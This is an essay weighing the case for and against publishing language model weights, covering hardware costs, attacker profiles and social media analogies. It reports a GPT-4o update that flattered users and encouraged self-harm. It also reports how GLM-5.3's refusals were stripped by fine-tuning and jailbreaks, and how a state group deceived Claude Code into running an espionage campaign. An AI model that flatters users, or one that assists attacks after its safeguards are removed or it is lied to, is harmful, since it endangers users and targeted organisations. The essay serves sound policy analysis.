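# Releasing language model weights: misuse by anyone who can code, and what social media's simple algorithms show

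## What it means to release a model's weights, and who can use them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Almost everything it can do depends on its weights, which are billions or even trillions of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training text well. The result is a file, and anyone who has this file and a computer with enough memory to load it can run the model and change it.

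Some developers publish that file for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and they include Meta's Llama models and the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models from China. Other developers keep the file on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's models are closed in this way. People have disagreed since 2019 about whether developers should publish the weights of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, largely because nobody can take back a published file.

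News reports often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence with few restrictions on using or changing it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and that some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences. They describe a seven-step scale of openness. At the first step, no outsider can use the model. The next steps are chat apps, API access and fine-tuning by API. At the fifth, developers release the weights alone, and at the last, they release weights, code and data with no limits on use. The dispute begins at the fifth step, since the weights are enough to run a model and alter it.

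Having a model's weights is not enough to understand it. The Chinese blogger 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, makes this point about Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A programmer can read source code line by line, whereas K3's file is 1.4 terabytes of numbers that people can retrain or compress but cannot read.

Developers build some safeguards into the weights, chiefly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. The others are filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and account bans, which all operate outside the model. A person who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not these outside safeguards. A developer can ship filters along with the weights, but anyone who has the model can easily disable them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien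 and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with the weights can also try to change the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves.

### Five properties of open-weight models

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) named five properties that set open models apart and traced both the benefits and the risks of release to those properties.

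First, releasing a model's weights broadens access to it. A developer may ask downloaders to accept a licence or confirm that they are researchers, but it can hardly check their answers, and malicious actors ignore the terms. Kapoor and colleagues make this point but add that practical barriers remain, including the need for expertise and the price of computing. Others who repeat the point tend to leave out that qualification.

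People who hold a model's weights can also compress them, remove parts or fine-tune them on their own data. A hospital can adapt a model to its notes, and a small country can adapt one to its language. But a user can also train a model to stop refusing requests. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning through an API, and researchers have undone safeguards that way too, but the developer chooses which changes to offer.

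Banks and clinics care about local use because running the model on their own machines keeps confidential data in the building.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hugging Face, a website that hosts such files, can delete its copy of a model. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier for many casual users, though a motivated user will find the file elsewhere.

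Weak monitoring, the last of the five, depends on where the model runs. Nobody monitors its use on a private machine, and the developer can't see its use on a general-purpose cloud computer either. But some companies sell access to particular models on their own servers. Kapoor and colleagues note that these hosts know which model a customer is using, a detail central to much of the argument over who can misuse a large model. A developer could therefore arrange with the hosts for some monitoring.

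### Can anyone who can code use one?

The ability to code is a poor test of who could use a published model to cause harm, although worries about release are often put that way. People need less than coding skill to use a small model, and much more to use the largest ones.

What matters most is memory. A machine has to hold all the weights in fast memory at once, and the space they need is easy to work out:

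memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, a model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each, called quantization, reduces this to 7 gigabytes with some loss of quality, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Most people who rushed to run the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 at home in 2025 used small versions rather than the full model of 671 billion weights, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) from the technology site 爱范儿. DeepSeek had made these versions by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's output. A Mac mini could run the versions with 7 or 14 billion weights. With a free program named Ollama, starting one took a single typed command and no programming.

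Small models can do useful work, within limits. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested a model with 27 billion weights as an agent on one software task, varying the software that connected the model to its tools. The choice of software seldom affected whether the model finished the task. It mostly affected how many tokens (word fragments) the model used, which ranged from 17,416 to 2.4 million. The lower figure is practical on a single workstation. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found members who liked avoiding usage fees and refusals, and who sought out "uncensored" fine-tuned versions. They also complained that open models lagged behind closed ones in general ability, and one estimated that an Apple machine would have to run for six years to cover its price.

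A model with hundreds of billions of weights needs data-centre hardware. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, ran it at a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. Compressed to 4 bits, it took up about 465 gigabytes and needed four of Nvidia's B200-class processors; without compression it would have needed eight or more. The Chinese business outlet 字母榜, in *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), says eight of the older H200 cards are enough and that a server with them costs 1.88 million yuan, or roughly $270,000.

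Kimi K3 is larger again, at 2.8 trillion weights. It uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, because it selects 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks at each step, but all 896 have to be in memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator cards. 字母榜 estimates that the cards alone cost 25.6 million yuan, about $3.7 million, while 快刀青衣 estimates a little over 17 million yuan for the hardware. 快刀青衣 also says the hardware draws nearly 45 kilowatts at full load, far more than a household supply can deliver. No individual hacker is going to buy this equipment at either price.

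Very few people need to run such a model on their own hardware. Moonshot itself sells access to K3 for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. GLM-5.2 costs $1.40 and $4.40. A million tokens is several novels' worth of text. The journalist 张 (2026) reported in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* that hosting companies including Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean already supported K3 on the day its weights came out. A customer of one of these companies needs a way to pay and a few lines of code.

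Owning the machine rarely saves money, either. The $270,000 that server costs would buy about 60 billion tokens of GLM-5.2's output from a host. *Thomson* (2026) describes an organisation with enough traffic to make ownership worthwhile. Its system processed 370 billion tokens within months, and the organisation saved 19.7% by running GLM-5.2 itself instead of using outside hosts. For the Taiwanese manufacturer, Peng and colleagues calculated that running GLM on the company's own hardware cost 40.1% less than using Claude through an API if other teams shared the machines, and 43.8% more if one project reserved them. That comparison covers a single developer over eight weeks, so the percentages will not generalise well, but it suggests that saving money is a weak reason to run a large model privately. Privacy is a stronger reason, and for a malicious actor it is the main one. Zhang, Li and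 colleagues (2026) observe in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that a local model needs no cloud account and leaves no audit trail with a provider.

Instead of buying a server or paying a host by the token, a person can rent bare machines by the hour. Kapoor and colleagues cited a cloud price of $1.80 an hour for one A100 card, an older Nvidia processor, in February 2024. If newer cards cost three times as much, eight of them would cost about $1,000 a day. Someone who wanted to run an altered GLM-5.2 for a week could afford that, provided they knew how to set up a model across several processors and were willing to have an account with a cloud company.

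Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it. To change every weight, a computer has to store several extra numbers for each one, and the usual rule of thumb is 16 bytes per weight. For GLM-5.2, that comes to 12 terabytes, more than 60 B200 cards' worth of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, a good gaming card can fine-tune a model of 7 or 14 billion weights. Consistent with the difficulty of fine-tuning large models, in early September 2026 the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's next model and the same size as GLM-5.2, showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions but only three fine-tuned ones, though versions that people keep to themselves don't appear there. Yet Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically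 to disable safeguards, most of them probably small.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published by Z.ai and the AI safety group Concordia AI, argues that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing and expertise that the risk of strengthening malicious actors "is concentrated among well-resourced actors". Z.ai publishes such models, so it has an interest in the barrier looking high. The framework also sorts users into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with one server, professional teams, and actors with resources like a model developer's. It argues that how these tiers interact matters most. This weakens its claim about well-resourced actors, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download and use unmodified.

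Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view of the costs, arguing that "the resource barrier has collapsed" because of open weights, consumer hardware and cheap hosting. Their evidence comes mostly from smaller models and from hosted prices, including those of closed models, and the use they mainly consider is writing convincing phishing messages. They are surely right about that use, but it does not follow that almost any motivated person can run K3 unobserved. Smaller versions do lower the barrier, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues about countries that own few advanced processors, but they are generally weaker, and Moonshot released no official small K3. The barrier also falls over time. The same paper cites Stanford University's finding that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and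 October 2024. The hardware barrier therefore protects mainly against private use of the newest and largest models, and only for a while.

### From GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four language models, but did not publish them all at once because it feared large-scale disinformation. It released them from smallest to largest, finishing in November, and Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during that time. The largest had 1.5 billion weights, about a five-hundredth as many as GLM-5.2, and would now run on a phone.

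Instead of releasing the weights of its LLaMA models on a schedule, Meta offered them to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights, so people could get them without filling in the form. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, later wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to complain about how the company had handled the release.

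Open-weight models came close to the most capable models in 2025. In January, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1, one of OpenAI's leading models, on a number of tests. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI fine-tuned the models for harm before release, as an attacker might, and reported that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

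Three releases followed within ten weeks in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 appeared on 16 June, and CAISI (2026), the US government body that tests advanced models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July under its own licence, which sets extra terms for large commercial services. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold the weights back for two weeks, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners tested it first. The weights came out on 25 August, three days early according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The delay lasted eleven days, whereas OpenAI had spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months for fear of fake news.

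GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain to training done after the base model was built. A developer did that training at a developer's scale, but the result means that people who retrain published weights can add abilities as well as remove refusals.

Some people would withhold capable models because, once the weights are out, any malicious actor with the means can use them, and nobody can undo the release. Their opponents point to the ranking algorithms of the big social media platforms, which decide which posts a user sees and in what order. These algorithms were far simpler than a language model, and the companies kept them closed. If they still did great damage, the opponents argue, then neither a system's power nor the publication of its workings explains the harm, and it matters more who runs the system and for what purpose. Advocates of withholding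 reply that only the platform's owner could use its ranking algorithm for their own ends, whereas anyone who downloads a released model can do so. Others would set the comparison aside and judge each release by how much risk it adds beyond what would exist without it.

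## The case for withholding weights: anyone can turn a released model to harm

The argument for withholding has five premises:

1. Some people want to do serious harm.
2. A capable enough model helps them do it.
3. They can remove the refusals that a developer trains into published weights.
4. Nobody can watch what they do with a model on their own machines.
5. The developer cannot take the weights back if the harm proves worse than expected.

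If all five hold, a developer who publishes the weights gives dangerous people a tool and can no longer stop them from using it. Advocates conclude that the developer should not publish. The argument covers only models that are "capable enough", so it gives no reason to withhold one that can only tidy up emails.

There is plenty of evidence that models help malicious actors a little. Bengio and colleagues find that criminal use of models for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or serious it is. AI companies have also caught state-linked groups using their models in cyberattacks.

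Arguments about graver harm rely more on predictions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects statements like this one. A few weeks before that article, Lambert had objected that GLM-5.3 was by then about as capable as Mythos Preview, that anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and that little had visibly changed. By 30 October, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this objection but admitted to being nervous about it.

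### A small share of a large number

At least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week when Bengio and colleagues wrote. Suppose that one in a million of them would use a model to do something terrible. That is 700 people. For fraud, the damage grows roughly in line with the number of fraudsters. For a rare catastrophe, what matters is whether anybody succeeds at all. If n people try independently, and each has a probability q of success, then:

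chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 700 people and a 0.5% chance each, the result is 97%. With a chance of one in 100,000 each, it is 0.7%. These inputs are invented, but they show why both sides can accept that malicious users are very rare and still disagree completely about q and how far a model raises it.

Most of those 700 million people use closed systems, so a closed developer faces the same 700 would-be attackers. It can refuse, ban or report each one, which a developer who has published the weights can't do. The share of malicious users may also be higher among people who run models privately, though the banks and clinics that do so for good reasons bring it back down.

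### What it costs to remove safeguards

In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated settings between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique. None of the three techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, shows that two of them failed because Anthropic doesn't give its customers the access they require. The third needs only an ordinary conversation, and it worked on GLM-5.3 64% of the time. That reflects weak safety training at Z.ai, and a closed model could be just as weak. The 100% rate came from altering the weights, which an outsider can do only if the developer has published them.

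According to Vonk, Anthropic spent roughly $4,400 on about 2,200 hours of processor time to alter the model. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200 to do the same.

Most users will never need to spend even that, because other people posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release. For some purposes, an unaltered model is enough. CAISI, part of NIST, assessed GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

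A closed developer that ships weak safeguards can repair them the same week, but a decision to publish weights has to be right the first time, and current tests are not good enough to ensure that. James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), cites the machine learning professor David Krueger on this point. Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It released the model anyway, but in closed form, so it can still tighten the filters or withdraw the model if the worry proves justified.

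This makes waiting the less harmful mistake, because a developer can publish next year what it withholds today. But without a limit, the same reasoning would justify withholding every model, since some doubt remains even about those that people have downloaded for years without disaster. An advocate of withholding still has to say how much doubt justifies withholding a model.

### Why attackers might avoid a closed model

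Soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, the security researcher Joshua Saxe explained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* how monitoring discourages misuse. An attacker using a frontier model could open fake accounts and could often talk the model into helping, but couldn't avoid being logged. If anybody discovered the operation later, defenders could read the provider's record of its methods, goals and targets. Saxe compares this to hiding in a panopticon, a prison where a guard may be watching any cell at any moment. The risk of exposure "seems to have been costly enough" to hold attackers back, Saxe writes, even though the models refused imperfectly.

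Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 ended this dilemma because it was good enough for long hacking tasks and would run on eight H200 cards "in a warehouse somewhere". Saxe also expects criminals to sell each other access to altered open-weight models, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. If such a market grows, customers won't need the cards or the skill to set them up.

The deterrent effect is uncertain because nobody can count the attacks that would-be attackers decided against. There is some evidence that attackers want what Saxe describes. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's restrictions. He added that much of the AI-made malware seen so far was poor, and that attackers' skill had not caught up with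 their ambitions.

One objection is that people misuse closed models too. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes the best-known case. Anthropic discovered the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The operators lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that humans stepped in at only a handful of decisions.

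The safeguards failed, and monitoring did not prevent the intrusions, but it did end the campaign. Over about ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and warned the victims and the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, the victims might still have noticed strange activity on their networks, but no outside company would have had records linking the thirty targets or accounts to close.

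The case is limited as evidence because Anthropic is the main source and can report only the campaigns it detected. It also counts slightly against Saxe's theory, since a state group with good reason to hide chose a closed American model. Presumably open models weren't good enough in 2025, in which case closed models will become less attractive to such groups as open ones improve.

Saxe thinks Anthropic and the US authorities were wrong to keep Mythos from most defenders, since a closed model exposes the attackers who use it. Saxe would accept some attackers reaching closed frontier models if defenders could not get them quickly otherwise. Saxe does not conclude that developers should withhold weights, but the deterrent effect of exposure is a reason not to publish them, as well as a reason to share closed models more widely.

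### Which malicious actors gain most

"Malicious actor" covers a teenager with a grudge and a foreign intelligence service, and a release does not help them equally. Zhang's taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers running from least to most capable. Zhang gives two worked examples, one for biological or chemical attack and one for cybercrime:

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Criminal group of five |
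|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Tier 2: runs own copy of a model | Tier 3: builds tools and workflows around models |
| Prior knowledge of the field | Tier 3: some specific expertise | Tier 2: knows the concepts, follows instructions |
| Organisation | Tier 1: works alone | Tier 2: informal leadership |
| Infrastructure | Tier 2: shared university laboratory | Tier 3: equipment under the group's own control |
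| Money | Tier 1: under $1,000 | Tier 3: $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Tier 4: one to six months | Tier 2: a day to a week |

Comparing Zhang's tiers with the costs of running and altering a model gives a rough ranking of attackers by what they would gain from a release, though Zhang does not rank them this way.

The criminal group seems to gain the most from released weights. It can afford to rent eight cards at about $1,000 a day, and it needs them for only a week. It probably cannot remove a model's refusals itself, since Zhang puts changing the weights at tier 4, but it can download a version that somebody else has altered. The group lacks knowledge of its targets, which a closed model might refuse to supply or a provider might notice it asking for.

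The lone researcher, by contrast, has a budget under $1,000. That buys less than a day on those eight cards, so the researcher has to use a small model or buy access from a host, which may keep records. Zhang's description also says this person has hardly used AI beyond consumer chat tools, which fits badly with tier 2. The researcher already knows the biology and mainly wants help with planning. A release therefore helps the researcher less, though the harm if the plan worked would be far greater.

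An amateur with no money or skill gains little directly and depends on someone else to alter and host a model, which is why the black market that Saxe predicts matters so much. States gain concealment from published weights, but they gain the least ability because they can train their own models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests in a post on the company's website that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and handed only to the Chinese military and security services.

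Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Many of those budgets would cover Anthropic's $4,400, but none would cover the hardware for Kimi K3.

Zhang also surveyed the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026 and found that those describing likely attackers came mostly from closed developers. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely said nothing in public about the attackers they had in mind. Z.ai is an exception, with a framework that has four tiers of user.

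### From weak systems to strong ones

Like opponents of withholding, people who warn about more powerful AI appeal to social media. In *The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 talk, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, called social media humanity's first contact with AI. They argued that a simple system that picked posts to hold people's attention had done enormous damage, and that companies were now racing to release a far more powerful kind of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm that maximises clicks can learn what its users like but can also change them into people whose clicks are easier to predict, and that a cleverer algorithm would be better at changing them.

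Harris and Raskin were worried about competition between companies, and Russell about giving any machine the wrong goal, which a closed developer can do as easily as an open one. Neither argument was mainly about publishing weights. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at Berkeley, comes closest to that question. His *Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous* (2024) argues that models without safeguards would let malicious actors flood already vulnerable platforms with disinformation.

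According to this argument, social media's simple algorithms did great harm even though only a few companies controlled them. Language models are much more powerful, and releasing their weights lets many more people control them, so they should do even more harm.

Whether this follows depends on why the weak systems were harmful. A crude ranking algorithm could still matter because it chose what billions of people saw every day. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets a much more capable program but no audience. If the harm came from reach, then strength and number of users are the wrong things to extrapolate from, and the owners of large platforms remain the people to worry about. If the harm came from releasing a system whose effects nobody understood, the comparison is stronger. Platforms could at least change their algorithms once the effects became clear, but developers can't change copies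 of a model that people have already downloaded.

The case for withholding weights can also be made without the comparison to social media. OpenAI wrote in an April 2026 cybersecurity plan that malicious groups don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm, because capable mid-tier systems already give them an advantage. If so, stronger models should give them a larger one. But this also weakens the case for withholding, because mid-tier weights are already public, and withholding the next model wouldn't stop anyone from misusing them.

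### What the advocates want, and what they stand to gain

People who make this case disagree considerably about what should follow from it. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early academic version of it in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had mostly been good for software and AI, but argued that some models likely to appear soon might carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not publish those, "at least not initially". Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, still sees both sides, and says in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

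Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. The comparison assumes that a model would let people cause great destruction they couldn't cause before, which is the point in dispute. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes the dangers of open weights but deliberately recommends no policy.

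The two company leaders most often counted as supporters of withholding weights do not ask for a ban on releasing them. In *The Defender’s Window*, published in August 2026, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's president, warned that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* identifies the model as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Brockman's post linked to. OpenAI had been giving only trusted defenders access to its own strongest hacking abilities. But Brockman spends the rest of the post telling organisations how to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers do, and he does not ask Z.ai to withhold the model's weights.

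Amodei wrote in July 2026 that open weights potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because it is very difficult to add guardrails or monitor use, and because nobody can withdraw them. But he listed misuse as a secondary concern and said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory safety testing of all models, open and closed, before release. A closed developer whose model fails might delay release and improve its filters, but an open developer might never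 be able to publish the model if anyone can remove its safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI would profit from tighter controls on open-weight models. GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as its American rivals when it came out, and a customer who downloads it pays the two companies nothing. Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*, relayed a report in July that both were lobbying for such controls. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American laboratories from competition but said this had never been the goal. Vonk, who generally favours running models at home, thinks Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 can be "genuine concern and convenient at the same time".

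A company's commercial motive is a good reason to check its evidence, and outsiders can check some of it. CAISI, which has no model to sell, also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks up to that time, though it estimated that the model was about four months behind the best American ones. Supporters of open models can have commercial motives too. Jensen Huang, who argues for more open American models, runs Nvidia, which sells the processors that people need to run them.

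## The case for open release: platforms did harm with simple systems under company control

People who favour open release often argue from the past, and they tend to run three arguments together:

1. Ranking algorithms did great harm without frontier capability, so withholding frontier weights will not prevent great harm.
2. Companies kept those algorithms closed and ran them themselves, so company control does not make a system safe.
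3. Earlier alarms about releasing models, beginning with GPT-2, came to nothing, so the present one probably will too.

Each could be right while the others are wrong, and they support different policies.

The best-known advocates of openness say surprisingly little about social media. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that Jensen Huang promoted in July, compares open models with open-source software. Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) compares a model with a hammer. Mark Zuckerberg's *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) argues that large organisations with strong AI can hold off malicious actors with weaker AI, and cites Meta's policing of its own networks as a success. Only Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, treat social media as a failure, and the lesson they draw is about liability.

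### Harm without frontier capability

Even if ranking algorithms did great harm, the comparison with "simple algorithms" fits the early platforms better than the recent ones. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, traces how recommendation systems moved from basic filtering to deep learning and then to transformers, the network design behind language models.

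If the premise holds, systems without frontier capability can do great harm, so withholding frontier models would not prevent all such harm. Withholding could still be useful, because strong systems may do other kinds of harm. Governments control explosives even though most murders don't involve them. To show that withholding is useless, an advocate of openness would need to show that frontier models add no serious danger, and the history of social media provides no evidence about that.

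A better case for the same conclusion starts from the models that are already public. The security blog Educated Guesswork argues that current models can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks and produce convincing fakes, and that skilled users can use open models no matter what safeguards closed models have.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policy on catastrophic risks should be based on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse. In a follow-up for the institute, they call nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous models from spreading, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that nonproliferation is the wrong goal beyond a couple of years, but is open to using some of its measures within a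 broader strategy. Toner's position seems more defensible, because building resilience takes time and withholding a model may provide some of that time. Withholding models conflicts with building resilience mainly if governments treat the delay as an excuse not to prepare.

### Harm under company control

Companies ran the big platforms' ranking algorithms and kept them closed. If those algorithms did great harm, then company control does not guarantee that a system is safe.

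Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by contrasting social media with aviation and self-driving cars, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay. When a plane crashes, investigators can usually work out who was at fault, and the law makes that company pay, so the market rewards safety. Social media companies faced neither pressure. But publishing weights doesn't create these pressures, and it may weaken them. Yoav Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that the victim of a break-in by a model is better off when some company is legally responsible. Someone attacked by an anonymous person running an altered model at home has no company to pursue.

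The failure of company control is a good argument for outside scrutiny, and published weights provide some of that. Researchers can test a model as often as they like, study its internal workings, and know that nobody has changed it between experiments. But much of what matters on a platform lies outside the model, in the data about users, the company's internal experiments and the goal it sets for the system. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept the ranking systems of Facebook and Instagram private, so researchers could not learn by studying Llama why a post appeared in someone's feed. Someone who wants to prevent a repeat of social media's harms should ask for audits and access to company records, whether or not the weights are public.

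### Alarms that came to nothing

In 2019 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote a response to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. OpenAI released the model in stages and found no misuse. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) returns to the episode and quotes the policy analysts Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro on what they call the "Tech Panic Cycle", in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. Their examples include the printing press and the phonograph.

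False alarms are a reason to trust the next alarm less, especially if the same people raise it on the same kind of evidence. How much less depends on how many there have been. Suppose that ten releases each set off an alarm and none led to disaster. If every release carried the same risk p, the chance of no disasters would be (1 − p)¹⁰. With p at 26%, that chance is still about 5%. So ten false alarms make a very high risk per release unlikely, but they don't rule out a risk far higher than anyone would accept.

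The risk has probably changed too. GPT-2 could write a plausible fake news story but not a working exploit. In a 2023 essay, Howard advised against rushing, partly because of a forecast that transformative artificial general intelligence had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. That estimate now looks too low.

Some alarms about technology were justified. Educated Guesswork lists realistic sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults among the things existing models can produce, as some people had feared. The panic cycle also leaves out technologies that deserved the fear. In the same essay, Howard mentions leaded petrol, whose inventor had suffered from lead poisoning and which companies kept selling because it was so profitable.

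### What its advocates want from openness

Even if all three arguments succeeded, they would only weaken the reasons for withholding model weights. The case for publishing them needs its own reasons, and much of it is about power.

Howard sets out the argument about power most fully. He argues that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm. The only way to make one safe is to offer people a narrow service, such as a chat window, instead of the model itself. But whoever has the full model can do much more than the service's customers, including fine-tuning it, studying it and using it to build a better one. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this gap becomes enormous, and anyone who wants power will try to steal the weights, bribe an employee or train a model of their own. Restriction would then leave full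 models in the hands of the rich and the unscrupulous and limit everyone else to the narrow service.

Howard proposes instead to give everyone access and trust that most people will use models to create and protect. This works if having more defenders improves the defense. It works much less well if one attacker can do damage faster than thousands of people can repair it, and that problem would be worst with the extremely powerful AI that the argument assumes.

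Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, makes a version of this case that is closer to the worry about platforms. In remarks that Belshaw reproduces in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun expects people to stop consulting sources and put nearly every question to a personal assistant. He argues that it would be very dangerous if a handful of companies supplied all of those assistants. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he compares models to newspapers, each with its own bias, and wants many assistants built on a shared open model. He dismisses the security alarms by pointing out that email also brought spam and scams, and people dealt with them.

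He worries about who decides what billions of people see, which is also why ranking algorithms mattered. Open weights would help by letting a small country or a newspaper build its own assistant without first training a model. But few people might use it, since most will probably use whatever comes with their phone or search engine. Everyone could still end up using the same two or three assistants, even if many open models were available.

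Zuckerberg's 2024 essay was more practical. He wanted developers to adapt their own models, protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and he complained about Apple's limits on Meta's apps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a second essay in August 2026, in which he warned against concentrated control of "superintelligence" and argued for distributing AI broadly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, asked in response why Meta thinks that it "or anyone" could control something exponentially smarter. If nobody can control such a system, distributing it broadly does not balance power.

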